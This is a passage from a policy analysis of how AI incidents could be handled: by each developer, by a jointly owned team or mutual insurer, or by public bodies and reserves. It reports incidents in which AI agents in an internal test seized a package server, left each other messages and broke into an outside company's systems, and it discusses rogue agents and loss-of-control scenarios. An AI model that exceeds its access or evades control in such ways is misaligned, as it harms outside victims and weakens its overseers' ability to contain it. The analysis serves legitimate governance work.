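The practices are too new for anyone to know how well they work, and a developer can ignore them without penalty. National Law Review predicts that they will become a benchmark for whether a company designed and deployed its AI with reasonable care. If courts agree, a developer that skipped the drills could have to explain why after an incident.

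### What the law requires

Current law also treats the developer as responsible, but mostly requires it to plan and report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that describes how they identify and respond to these incidents.

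California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers harm on a catastrophic scale, and deaths or injuries caused by loss of control or by tampering with or stealing model weights. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. An incident that injures nobody, like the one at Hugging Face, would probably have to involve such deception to qualify.

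New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. A company with systems in both states will in practice work to the shorter deadline, so it will need someone who can judge over a weekend whether an event must be reported.

The EU AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the European AI Office without undue delay. Companies can sign the Act's Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Signatories agree to file a first report within two days of learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. They also agree to give the people who manage these risks enough staff, money and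 computing power. That commitment comes closest to a duty to maintain response capacity, but it sets no minimum.

More rules may follow. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act is named for the power to turn a model off. To meet any legal duty to do that, a developer would have to find every copy of the model, which took OpenAI several days in July.

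The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is not legally binding. President Trump signed it with the heads of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). All three would operate separately at each company. They could lead a board to give its company's response team more attention, but the Accord does not give any company the right to call on another's staff.

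In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed a similar division of labour. It called on governments to require developers, companies that host models, businesses that deploy them, and users to secure the systems they control. Assigning responsibility this way is sensible when one party controls the whole system. It also suits OpenAI, because it leaves part of the burden with those who deploy and use its models. The blueprint calls for stronger public institutions as well, so OpenAI does not present company-level security as sufficient on its own.

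### A developer with few staff

Covering the five phases would take a lot of people for a company with 40 employees. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time staff before holidays and illness. Whoever is on duty would also need forensic investigators and engineers to call. Under SB 53, a developer above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold does not have to publish a plan for responding to critical incidents, but it still has to report them.

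Supporters of company-level capacity can reply that a small developer does not need a large developer's team. The Frontier Model Forum wants response infrastructure to match the number and severity of incidents an institution expects, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that the right arrangement varies by company. A small developer can keep a forensic firm on contract, automate its shutdowns and run fewer agents at once. If it still cannot respond to a plausible failure, its leaders should not be satisfied with the risk, and under the federal practices they should not start the run.

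This last reply is the most convincing, because the damage an agent can cause depends on its capabilities and access, and a small company can build a very capable one. But accepting it makes response capacity a cost of entry that the largest developers can most easily afford. Contractors reduce this problem when incidents happen one at a time. In a common-cause incident, several clients would call the same firm at once, and a small customer might wait longest.

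### Weights that nobody can recall

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are the clearest exception to the claim that the developer can stop an incident. O'Brien and colleagues exclude these models from their framework because the restrictions they propose would be largely unenforceable. If someone discovers a dangerous capability a month after release, the developer can remove the files from its page, but it can't delete the copies on other people's machines.

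They recommend keeping control over access to frontier models. Supporters of capacity inside each developer can therefore argue that the response to an open-weight incident begins before release, when the developer decides whether it can accept being unable to recall the model. This approach helps with future models but not with those already in circulation. It also makes defenders' work harder, since Hugging Face's investigators turned to an open-weight model when commercial ones refused to help them.

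A second reply is to make whoever controls a copy of the model responsible for it. OpenAI's blueprint would require hosting companies and deployers to secure their own systems, and a cloud provider can shut down a copy that it hosts. The original developer can still help by reproducing the dangerous behaviour and telling others how to detect it. However, someone running the model on private hardware for a criminal purpose will not follow these rules. Finding and stopping that person is a job for the police, as it is when a model's weights are stolen.

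### Victims outside the industry

About half of the incidents developers disclosed between July and October 2026 reached an outside party, according to TechRadar. The victims included a government health portal and several companies, none of which was training or testing an agent at the time. The federal practices address developers and possibly deployers, so such organisations have to work out their own response.

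A TechRadar contributor whose company sells security services points out that the monitoring the agencies recommend leaves out the accounts and access tokens an agent uses to act on someone else's systems. The practices also call for the developer to revoke the credentials it controls, so the victim has to find and cancel the rest.

Late notice makes an incident harder to investigate because many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days. A victim that waited 84 days for a warning, as Australia's government did, would have six days left to save the evidence. Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies in May. By then, an organisation that keeps logs for 90 days would have lost those from the day of the breach.

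Supporters of company-level capacity have a reasonable answer on notification. Under the federal practices, developers should already warn everyone whose systems an agent compromised, and a developer with good logs is best able to identify them. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in the NIST workshop also wanted contracts to cover incident notices and vendor responsibilities in more detail. Such terms would help a company whose own supplier's agent causes an incident, but not an organisation that has no contract with the developer, such as the medical distributor in the earlier example, which might not know whose agent was involved.

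On repairs, supporters can say that the victim knows its own systems best, for the same reasons that the developer knows its own. That is true of a company like Hugging Face, but for a small victim it mostly means having to do the work itself, and the developer's response team has no duty to help. Making the developer pay compensation would fit the principle that it should bear the cost of the risks it creates, but the payment might take years, and the distributor needs investigators that weekend.

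## The case for a team and reserve owned jointly by developers

A response team owned jointly by several developers could send investigators to the medical distributor that weekend, if its members had agreed to help victims as well as each other. No AI developer has yet caused a catastrophe, so specialists hired by a single company to respond to one would spend nearly all their time on other work. A team serving six developers would get more practice because it would see serious incidents more often, and it could apply what it learned at one company to the others.

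Those lessons should transfer fairly well, because developers train and test agents in similar ways. When OpenAI's agents took over their package server, any competitor with a similar server had reason to check it that week. A shared team could have told other developers what to look for, such as agents leaving each other messages on the server. Some threats may also be too large for any one developer to address, as *AI Security Priorities* argues about foreign states' attacks on AI companies.

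Public trust gives developers a more selfish reason to cooperate. The Live Science opinion piece *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* calls the largest AI firms "hostages of one another". It points out that US public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, so a failure at one plant hurt the whole industry.

Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* why competition may not solve this problem. Customers can compare how often chatbots make things up, but a rare disaster would damage trust in every developer, so competitors would bear most of the damage caused by a company that cuts corners. He also describes the unilateralist's curse, a problem that would remain even if every developer meant well. As more developers act separately on imperfect information, it becomes more likely that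 one of them will make a harmful choice in good faith. OpenAI's on-call staff made a smaller mistake of this sort on 27 June, when they let the test continue.

The evidence on trust comes from other industries, and it gives more direct support for preventing accidents than for responding to them. A team responding after an accident can limit the damage but may not win back much trust. This may be why the most developed proposal for a jointly owned body is for an insurer rather than a team of responders.

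### A mutual insurer

A mutual is an insurance company owned by its policyholders. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose one for frontier AI developers in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. They think liability law is too weak to manage the risks because courts are slow and poorly equipped, and because most cases end in a settlement drafted by lawyers, without experts investigating what went wrong. A mutual would put the developers' own money at stake, enforce standards, have peers review incidents, and pool safety research.

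Trout's 2025 article gives the economic reasoning in more detail. He wants a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, to cover a few major developers for the catastrophic risks that insurance policies typically exclude, such as the failure of critical infrastructure and harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. He expects conventional insurers to refuse this business, exclude most of the important risks, or charge premiums of more than a tenth of the maximum payout. Trout reported in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that some insurers have already begun to exclude AI risks from their policies.

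The insurer would set standards as conditions of cover. For example, it could refuse to insure long training runs until a developer had shown that its automatic shutdown worked. It could also inspect members and charge careless ones more. Any insurer can do this, but Trout argues that mutuals tend to do it better. A mutual's customers own it, so they gain directly when losses fall. They also understand each other's work and can put pressure on a member that takes too many risks with their money.

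After an incident, an insurer decides whether to pay, and it can refuse if the policyholder broke the terms. A mutual could withhold payment until its reviewers had the records they needed, which could give those reviewers a stronger position than METR and Redwood had at OpenAI. If the review found a weakness that other members shared, the mutual could make fixing it a condition of every member's cover.

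The mutual could also fund safety research. Each company has a reason to do too little of it, because it is expensive at the start and competitors can often copy the results. If the mutual paid, the companies that benefited would already have contributed. Trout expects it to fund methods for controlling untrustworthy agents and tests for dangerous capabilities, both of which would help responders. He does not expect it to pay for speculative new ways of building AI unrelated to its members' existing products.

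A team on call would add a fourth function to standards, peer review and research, which all happen before or after an incident. It would suit an insurer, which saves money whenever someone stops the damage early. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, note that Benjamin Franklin's fire mutual of 1752 improved firefighters' equipment in Philadelphia. The AI equivalent might be to buy forensic tools and reserve computing power, which is much easier than employing responders.

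Trout thinks a mutual of this kind is unlikely to form by itself. According to a Lawfare analysis of competition and AI safety, a company that invests more in safety releases its models later and loses customers. Trout therefore wants a law that requires catastrophe cover and bars "pure captives", subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Without that bar, he expects companies like Google DeepMind and Microsoft to insure themselves, which would leave the mutual without the members it most needs.

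Another way to bring developers together would be to make them share liability for a catastrophe. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a scheme that would tie each firm's finances to the conduct of its peers. Developers might then set up a mutual insurer, as many of the largest US law firms have done despite competing fiercely. Trout doubts that shared liability alone would make developers cooperate.

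The evidence for mutuals is encouraging but indirect. Trout finds that nearly all prominent examples of insurers successfully acting as regulators involve mutuals. However, prominent successes are a selected group, and none involved insuring a technology that changes as quickly as AI. His case studies also suggest that insurers price risks reasonably well when they know what could go wrong, but badly when they do not. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on AI insurance, is more tentative and lists a developers' mutual as one possible tool alongside catastrophe bonds and government backstops.

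Trout and Dattani also have a commercial interest in their proposal. Trout is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which develops insurance and safety standards for AI, and NBC News' *Insurance companies are trying to avoid big payouts by making AI safer* quotes Dattani speaking for the company. Anthropic, Google and Meta are among the 50 backers of a consortium helping to develop AIUC's certification standard. Trout says that AIUC did not fund the research for his 2025 article.

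### Sharing information and standards

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement shows how much competitors will already share voluntarily. It covers vulnerabilities, such as ways to get past a model's safeguards; threats, such as signs that someone is trying to gain unauthorised access to a model; and capabilities of concern, such as skill at cyberattacks or acting autonomously. Members may use what they learn only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security. The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it does not describe any.

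The Forum kept the agreement narrow so that members would send each other information they could use. That makes sense for steady exchange between specialists, but it fits the emergency at Hugging Face less well. The agreement's threat category concerns attacks on AI models, but in this case AI models carried out the attack. The Forum plans to admit more AI companies and explore sharing with governments, but neither step would supply anyone to answer an urgent request.

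*AI Security Priorities* proposes an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI with shared operational functions, which would be closer to a response body. In other industries, ISACs collect reports of attacks from their members and send out warnings. For the paper, more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields ranked areas of work. They placed information and incident sharing second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness, and response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness. These rankings are expert opinion, and nobody has measured the savings.

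Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, the testing company connected with several of the year's incidents. The paper discloses that some of its recommendations, such as those on testing, auditing, public-private partnerships and security standards, could expand the market for what Irregular sells. The sharing centre is not among these examples, so the conflict seems weaker there. RAND had independent reviewers check the recommendations.

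How much an ISAC could do in an emergency depends on which operations its members share. A duty desk that compares alerts from every member mostly needs their reports, while engineers who work on a member's systems need accounts, training and permission to make changes to them. A desk could probably have matched Hugging Face's evidence to OpenAI in July, but it could not have stopped the tests on 19 July.

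The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) also shares information and sets deadlines for reporting. These deadlines could matter a great deal in a case like the Medicare portal, if the developer already knew about the access.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning another kind of joint body, one that sets standards. OpenAI announced the work on 15 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), and Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported it the same day. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that polices US brokers under government oversight.

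Later details come from unnamed people familiar with the plan. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies mean to proceed without government oversight and hope to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Prothom Alo, a Bangladeshi newspaper that summarised the report, the body would turn the companies' safety promises into testable standards. The companies have not decided whether it would test models itself.

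The plan involves the government less than the companies first wanted, as Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a body backed by Washington and funded by developers, with a majority-independent board. Developers would initially submit models voluntarily up to 30 days before release, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

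AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that certifiers hired by developers lose nothing when they are wrong. US car insurers, by contrast, fund a body that rates how well cars avoid crashes, and they want accurate ratings because they pay the claims. This incentive gives the mutual an advantage over the planned standards body.

| Arrangement | What members share | Closest it comes to incident response |
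|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Information | Helps members improve their plans beforehand |
| SAFE | Information | Deadlines could bring earlier warnings |
| AI ISAC | Information and some operations | A duty desk, or responders if members agree to share them |
| Planned standards body | Standards, possibly model testing | Could require members to keep or join a response team |
| Mutual insurer | Money, incident reviews and research | Pays for losses and could fund a team |

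### A charter for shared responders

A body that sends people into competing companies needs stricter rules than one that only sends them warnings. The charter sketched below is meant to settle in advance the arguments most likely to waste time during an incident.

Any company that trains frontier models could join if it met published criteria. Companies that host models or rent out computing power could also join, since responders may need their help. Before it could call on the team, each new member would complete a drill with them to check that the team's accounts worked and that the member's on-duty staff knew whom to let in.

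Nine people would sit on the governing board. Five would be independent, with experience in areas such as emergency response or computer forensics. Members would elect three, with one vote per company, and one of these seats would be reserved for a small developer. The last seat would go to someone from an organisation that AI agents might harm, such as a hospital. The board would set the budget and the rules, but a duty officer would decide where to send the team, so that a developer's competitors couldn't vote on whether to help it.

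**Who may call the team out.** A member could call the team out at any hour, and so could an outside organisation with evidence of a member's agent in its systems. Members would also have to notify the duty officer within an hour if an agent gained administrator-level control of a server, reached an outside system without permission, or appeared to be attempting either. This would apply even if the member's own staff thought the event was minor. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to report the takeover of its package server on 5 July, and perhaps the probing that its monitor flagged on 27 June. After a report, the duty officer could ask questions without having to send anyone.

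During an incident, the developer's incident manager would remain in charge of the developer's systems, because the developer knows them best. The team's leader would direct the visiting responders and could withdraw them. In a victim's network, the victim would be in charge. If one fault affected several developers, each would control its own systems while the team ran a joint investigation.

This arrangement leaves a developer free to ignore good advice, so the charter needs an exception for urgent cases. If nobody with authority answered within 30 minutes, the team's leader could pause the affected run. OpenAI has set a similar limit for its own staff, although giving outsiders the same power is a much bigger concession. Before a restart, the leader would put any objection in writing to the developer's chief executive. This rule is meant for decisions like OpenAI's restart of its cyber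 tests on 7 July.

The team would respond first to incidents that endangered life, then to those that were still spreading. Between similar cases, it would help whoever was less able to cope alone. How much each member paid would not affect the order.

Members would probably find the priority rule the hardest to accept. Suppose a large developer has stopped a runaway agent and wants ten investigators to work out what it did. An hour later, a start-up calls because its agent is still moving through a hospital supplier's network. Under the charter, most of the investigators would leave for the supplier, even if the large developer paid half the team's budget. A company that could not accept this would be better off hiring a forensic firm on an exclusive contract.

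The charter also needs a way to deal with members that break it. Expelling a careless developer would deny help to the company most likely to need it. If a mutual insured the members, it could instead make prompt notification a condition of cover, so a developer would risk losing its payout if it hid an incident. The team could still help contain the damage, and the developer would bear more of the cost.

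### Control by the largest developers

Any body that the largest developers create and fund could end up protecting them from competition. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* accuses the White House Accord of this. The Accord's controls match what the signatories already do, so if Congress later made them compulsory, smaller companies and open-weight developers would face the full cost of catching up. AI Central reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has also described the developers' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors.

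The objection applies more strongly to standards than to a shared response team. New standards usually cost a newcomer money, whereas a team provides help it could not easily afford alone. A company with 40 employees gains more from a shared night desk than Google does. The danger for newcomers is that the team might not admit them. Hassabis would exempt start-ups from his proposed testing, which would save them money, but exempting them from a response body would leave them with no team to call during an incident.

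Large developers have a selfish reason to let newcomers in. If one company's disaster damages trust in all of them, they should want help to reach a careless start-up quickly. But they might also prefer fewer competitors, so the charter should not depend on their goodwill. Any applicant the body rejects should get written reasons and a right to appeal to someone independent. An outside panel should choose the first independent board members, because a majority picked by the founders would reassure few newcomers.

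If the law required catastrophe cover and only one mutual sold it, the established developers that owned the mutual could effectively decide who was allowed to compete with them. Refusing to insure a reckless company is one of the main ways an insurer improves safety, but it would be hard to tell a fair refusal from one meant to keep out a competitor. Lawmakers could require the mutual to accept anyone who met published conditions, or they could allow a second insurer. However, Trout's analysis suggests that competing insurers would each invest less in preventing losses, because some of the benefit would go to their rivals' customers.

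Established developers could also keep standards too low. Under negligence law, courts often judge a company by comparing it with the rest of its industry. Trout warns that a single insurer might then help the weakest members catch up while resisting research that would raise the standard for everyone. He favours strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it followed normal practice. An independent majority on the board would also help, but the owners would still have a financial stake in its decisions.

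Hassabis wants his standards to apply to every frontier model, but TechCentral points out that he does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers such as DeepSeek submit theirs. A response team would not need power over DeepSeek to take a call from it. DeepSeek would be unlikely to give a team owned by its American competitors access to its systems, but it might well accept a warning. The duty desk should therefore be able to exchange urgent notices with companies that have not joined.

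## The case for a public team and reserve

A jointly owned team could warn DeepSeek about a dangerous agent, but it couldn't make DeepSeek stop it. It also couldn't compel an American developer that never joined, or a member that quit during an incident. A government can compel any company within its jurisdiction, which is the simplest argument for putting responders in a public body.

Supporters also argue that organizations harmed by an AI incident should be able to count on help whoever caused it, as they count on the fire service. A hospital or town council has no say in how developers run their tests and may not be a customer of any of them. A team owned by developers could promise this help, but its owners could withdraw the promise when they were short of money.

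Some measures require state authority. A private team cannot order a network operator to disconnect part of its network or make a cloud company hand over its records. The US government can evidently keep an AI model from users whatever its developer prefers. In 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

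### What researchers ask of government

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) contains an early list of requests. It covers three emergencies: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign actor stealing a model's weights, and users getting around a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each, it examines how the US government would find out and what it could do.

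In the loss-of-control scenario, a few employees at the developer believe its new model threatens national security but don't know whom to tell or whether anyone would take them seriously. Several of the recommendations address this problem. The government would interview developers' employees regularly, staff a hotline with people trained to recognise an AI emergency, and station auditors inside the companies, as it does with resident inspectors at nuclear plants. It would also write response plans with set triggers and rehearse them.

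Wasil and colleagues also want an AI emergency unit to forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments, and alert national security advisers when an emergency begins. It would be closer to a watch office than to a team of engineers who can clean up a victim's network. The resident auditors might be more useful in the first hours, since they would already be based at the developer and know its staff.

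The RAND study by Somani and colleagues gives government a similar role. Governments would agree with developers on what counts as a loss of control, track large computing resources, consider requiring incident reports, and protect employees who speak out. But the study leaves developers to prepare containment measures, so it supports public coordination more than it supports a public response team.

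The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, focuses on one source of danger, the automation of AI research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues list the government's ability to understand and respond to this automation as one of seven areas for action. They cite the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026 that would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and state whether the incident involved internal use of a model. This last disclosure matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test.

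Fist and colleagues also set two conditions for any new policy. It should cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared risks never appear, and it should not create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse. A public team would meet the first condition if it helped hospitals with ordinary cyberattacks when there were no AI incidents, but it would have more trouble meeting the second if it had a standing power to shut down companies' computers.

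Gruetzemacher makes the most demanding proposal. He wants governments to strengthen food supplies, pharmaceutical supply chains and the power system in advance, because severe containment measures, such as shutting down networks or power, would themselves harm a great many people. Leaders who know that the country can cope with a shutdown are more likely to order one in time. He considers this preparation much easier politically than slowing down AI development.

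His proposal considerably broadens the idea of a reserve. Developers might agree to stockpile computing power and forensic tools, but none has a reason to make sure pharmacies still have insulin when the network is down. The preparation would also be useful in a storm or a war, so the case for it doesn't depend on his view of how likely an AI catastrophe is.

### Finding out who is attacking

A government may have to decide how to respond to an attack before it knows who is behind it. RAND researchers tested this in a simulation of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, which brings together the president's senior security officials. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, in which rogue AI agents carry out a global cyberattack.

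Participants wanted very different responses, some of them incompatible, depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue agent. Many thought that the United States could not respond adequately with its current capabilities. They feared that if the attacker was a rogue agent, it might already have spread too widely for any response to work. They wanted fast analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed plan in place before a crisis.

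These opinions were formed in a game that assumed an attack far larger than anything in 2026, but the difficulty of identifying the attacker is real. Nobody connected the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI for nine days. That delay caused limited harm because the attack was over and the victim was a company. If the victim had been a military network, nine days of wrongly suspecting a foreign government could have been very dangerous. A public team would have an advantage in identifying attackers because it could compare a developer's logs with classified intelligence, which governments are unlikely to share with a team owned by companies.

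### A federal investigator

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI propose a different public body, a federal agency that can investigate serious AI incidents whether or not the developer agrees. In a Guardian article quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they write that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the Hugging Face incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent".

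The proposed model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents in the United States. The board can subpoena evidence and testimony, talk to employees and hire outside experts, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records. An AI investigator would have similar powers over documents, testimony and computer systems, and could work with groups such as METR.

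Arnold and Llerena would also limit the agency. It could investigate only after a clear trigger, and would have to keep to the incident in question. The law could protect certain confidential information, and one agency would take priority so that a developer did not face several investigations of the same event.

With these legal powers, an agency could have avoided the limits OpenAI set for METR and Redwood. It could have demanded the full set of transcripts on the first day and looked at OpenAI's safeguards. It might also have required OpenAI to make a preserved copy of the research model available for questioning under controlled conditions.

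However, investigating an incident is different from responding to it. The NTSB works out why a plane crashed, while fire crews and paramedics help the passengers. Investigators can take months and need independence from everyone involved, whereas responders need working accounts, tools and permission to change things within hours. If Arnold and Llerena's proposed agency had existed in July, it could have produced a much fuller account of the attack, but Hugging Face would still have had to rebuild its own machines.

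There are good reasons to keep incident response and investigation separate, even if both are public. An engineer who has just made a bad decision may be slow to admit it to a responder whose colleagues will publish a report about it. An investigator who helped choose the containment measures would later have to judge their own choice. The two teams could still share evidence, and the duty to preserve records would help both.

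### What public bodies can do now

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which the Trump administration renamed from CAISI, is the US centre that tests AI models. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. METR and Redwood used computing worth about 4% of that during six days at OpenAI, so about 25 investigations of that size would use up the centre's annual budget and leave nothing for staff.

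Congress may give the centre more money. A House bill would provide $20 million a year, and its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. In October 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the White House to give CAISSI enough money and technical expertise, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. They also want the Energy Department and its national laboratories to be able to test models for serious national security risks.

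All this money is for standards and testing. CAISI's recruitment notice, *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, describes a job evaluating models, tracking foreign AI and briefing officials. People with those skills would be valuable during an incident, but a larger budget would mostly pay for more testing unless Congress also gave the centre responders and required it to send them.

The UK's AI Security Institute is much larger than CAISSI. Transformer puts its funding at almost six times CAISSI's and its staff at more than three times, while the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts its budget at about eight times. These estimates suggest a budget between $60 million and $80 million a year. The institute's testers have found vulnerabilities in models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it works with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. But it is also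 mainly a testing body and has no direct regulatory powers.

CISA is closer to a response team, because it can send specialists to organisations that ask for help with a cyberattack. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, also requires it to make cybersecurity tools easier to get for local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals and community banks. Where appropriate, those tools can include advanced AI models. Access to these models could spare other victims the problem Hugging Face had when commercial models refused to analyse the attack. The order does not set up a team for AI incidents, and the practices CISA published with NIST and the NSA are voluntary.

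The White House's new Super Intelligence Force has a more limited mandate than its name suggests. In October 2026, President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the task force. It will consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organisations, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it has 120 days to write a report, and its charter proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Representative Lori Trahan criticised it for lacking a durable strategy backed by Congress.

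The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. It coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Prosecutors can punish someone who misuses a model and may deter others, but they don't restore a victim's systems.

The EU has the strongest legal powers over developers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission, through its AI Office, can demand documents from the maker of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model. It can also require the maker to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine a maker that refuses. These powers cover models on the European market, so they would be less useful against an agent that escaped during training in California.

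| Public body | Power over a developer | Likely part in an incident today |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Depends on voluntary agreements | Testing the model, technical advice |
| UK AI Security Institute | No direct regulatory powers | Testing the model, advice to other agencies |
| CISA | Mostly works by invitation | Technical help for victims who ask |
| Super Intelligence Force | Advisory | Recommendations to the president |
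| Justice Department | Investigation and prosecution | Pursuing attackers and other lawbreakers |
| EU AI Office | Documents, evaluations, recalls, fines | Restricting a model sold in the EU |

The closest thing to a public reserve of AI responders in US policy is the planned "AI National Security Strategic Reserve". The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered officials to begin setting it up within 120 days. Its members would be AI experts from outside government who help federal agencies with national security problems when needed. Agencies could presumably call on them during an incident at a developer, though the order does not specify their tasks.

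The memorandum also defines AI incident response, but its definition would fit the Hugging Face case poorly. It covers AI systems that lose data or underperform because of a malfunction or attack, whereas OpenAI's agents were performing extremely well when they broke into someone else's servers. If the government builds its reserve around this definition, it could end up with experts who protect federal AI systems but have no clear instructions to help anyone else.

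### Responders on contract

The EU already has a reserve that could serve as a model for an AI incident reserve. Under its Cyber Solidarity Act, which took effect in February 2025, the EU contracts private security companies in advance to help with serious cyberattacks. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs this Cybersecurity Reserve with €36 million from the EU budget over three years, or €12 million a year, which is not much more than CAISSI receives.

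A national cyber authority must request the reserve's help on a victim's behalf, and the incident must affect a critical sector, such as energy, health or transport. EU institutions and some non-EU countries that take part in the EU's digital funding programme can also request help. If several requests arrive together, ENISA considers how severe each incident is and whether it could spread across borders. The EU can use the contracted companies' leftover hours for preparation, such as testing an organisation's defences.

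An AI reserve could sign up forensic firms, groups that evaluate models, and cloud providers with spare computing power. The responders would keep their private jobs, so the government would not have to persuade them to accept a civil servant's salary. The government could also pay some companies specifically to help small victims, who are the least able to hire their own responders. The medical distributor from the earlier example might still not get help under the EU's rules, depending on whether its national authority considered it part of a critical sector.

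An AI reserve would need a faster timetable than the EU's. ENISA has up to 48 hours to answer a request, and Hugging Face had shut out OpenAI's agents within two and a half days, so an approval that took two days would have come when only repairs were left. An AI reserve could send an analyst immediately and decide later whether the case qualified for more help.

ENISA had been offering member states similar support on a smaller scale since 2022, but the reserve is new. It shows that governments can agree on who may call for help and who pays. There is much less evidence on how well the arrangement works in a large emergency, and none from an incident involving a runaway AI agent.

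### Pooling between countries

An AI agent can cross a border in seconds, as the Australian Medicare case showed. If a dangerous system becomes established in several countries, hiring more people for a national team will not be enough to contain it. Gruetzemacher warns that containment will then require either coordination between governments or action that violates another country's sovereignty.

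China has done more than the United States to include AI in its ordinary emergency system. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Guidelines issued that September sort generative AI incidents into ten categories and four severity levels. They follow the four phases that China uses for other disasters: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction.

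This gives Chinese officials a system for mobilising people and supplies, with responsibilities assigned in advance, but it doesn't mean they have a team able to contain an AI agent. The guidelines call for companies that provide AI services to do much of the work, and Zhang and colleagues describe preparedness throughout AI development as underdeveloped. Their proposals also focus on prevention, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

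Support for public institutions comes from more than one country. In September 2024, an international group of AI experts that included Andrew Yao, Zhang Hongjiang and Xue Lan called on governments to set up institutions for AI emergency preparedness. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) called for coordinated incident reporting and joint response between countries. Researchers from Renmin University of China and the University of Cambridge led the work, and contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent.

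The same report assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses. It also found clear gaps in emergency response and in cross-border information exchange and exercises. The assessment used only public information, so it would have missed secret arrangements between intelligence agencies. Even so, most of these countries seem to lack the basic channels a joint team would need.

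Countries could start by exchanging the names of duty officers and agreeing on what counts as an emergency. Joint exercises would then show, for example, whether an official in Canberra could reach someone at a developer in San Francisco on a Sunday. Sending responders abroad is much harder. The US government is unlikely to let Chinese engineers inspect OpenAI's model weights, and China would probably keep American engineers out of DeepSeek. The EU can pool responders because its members already share laws, institutions and a budget.

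### Pay, speed, politics and cost

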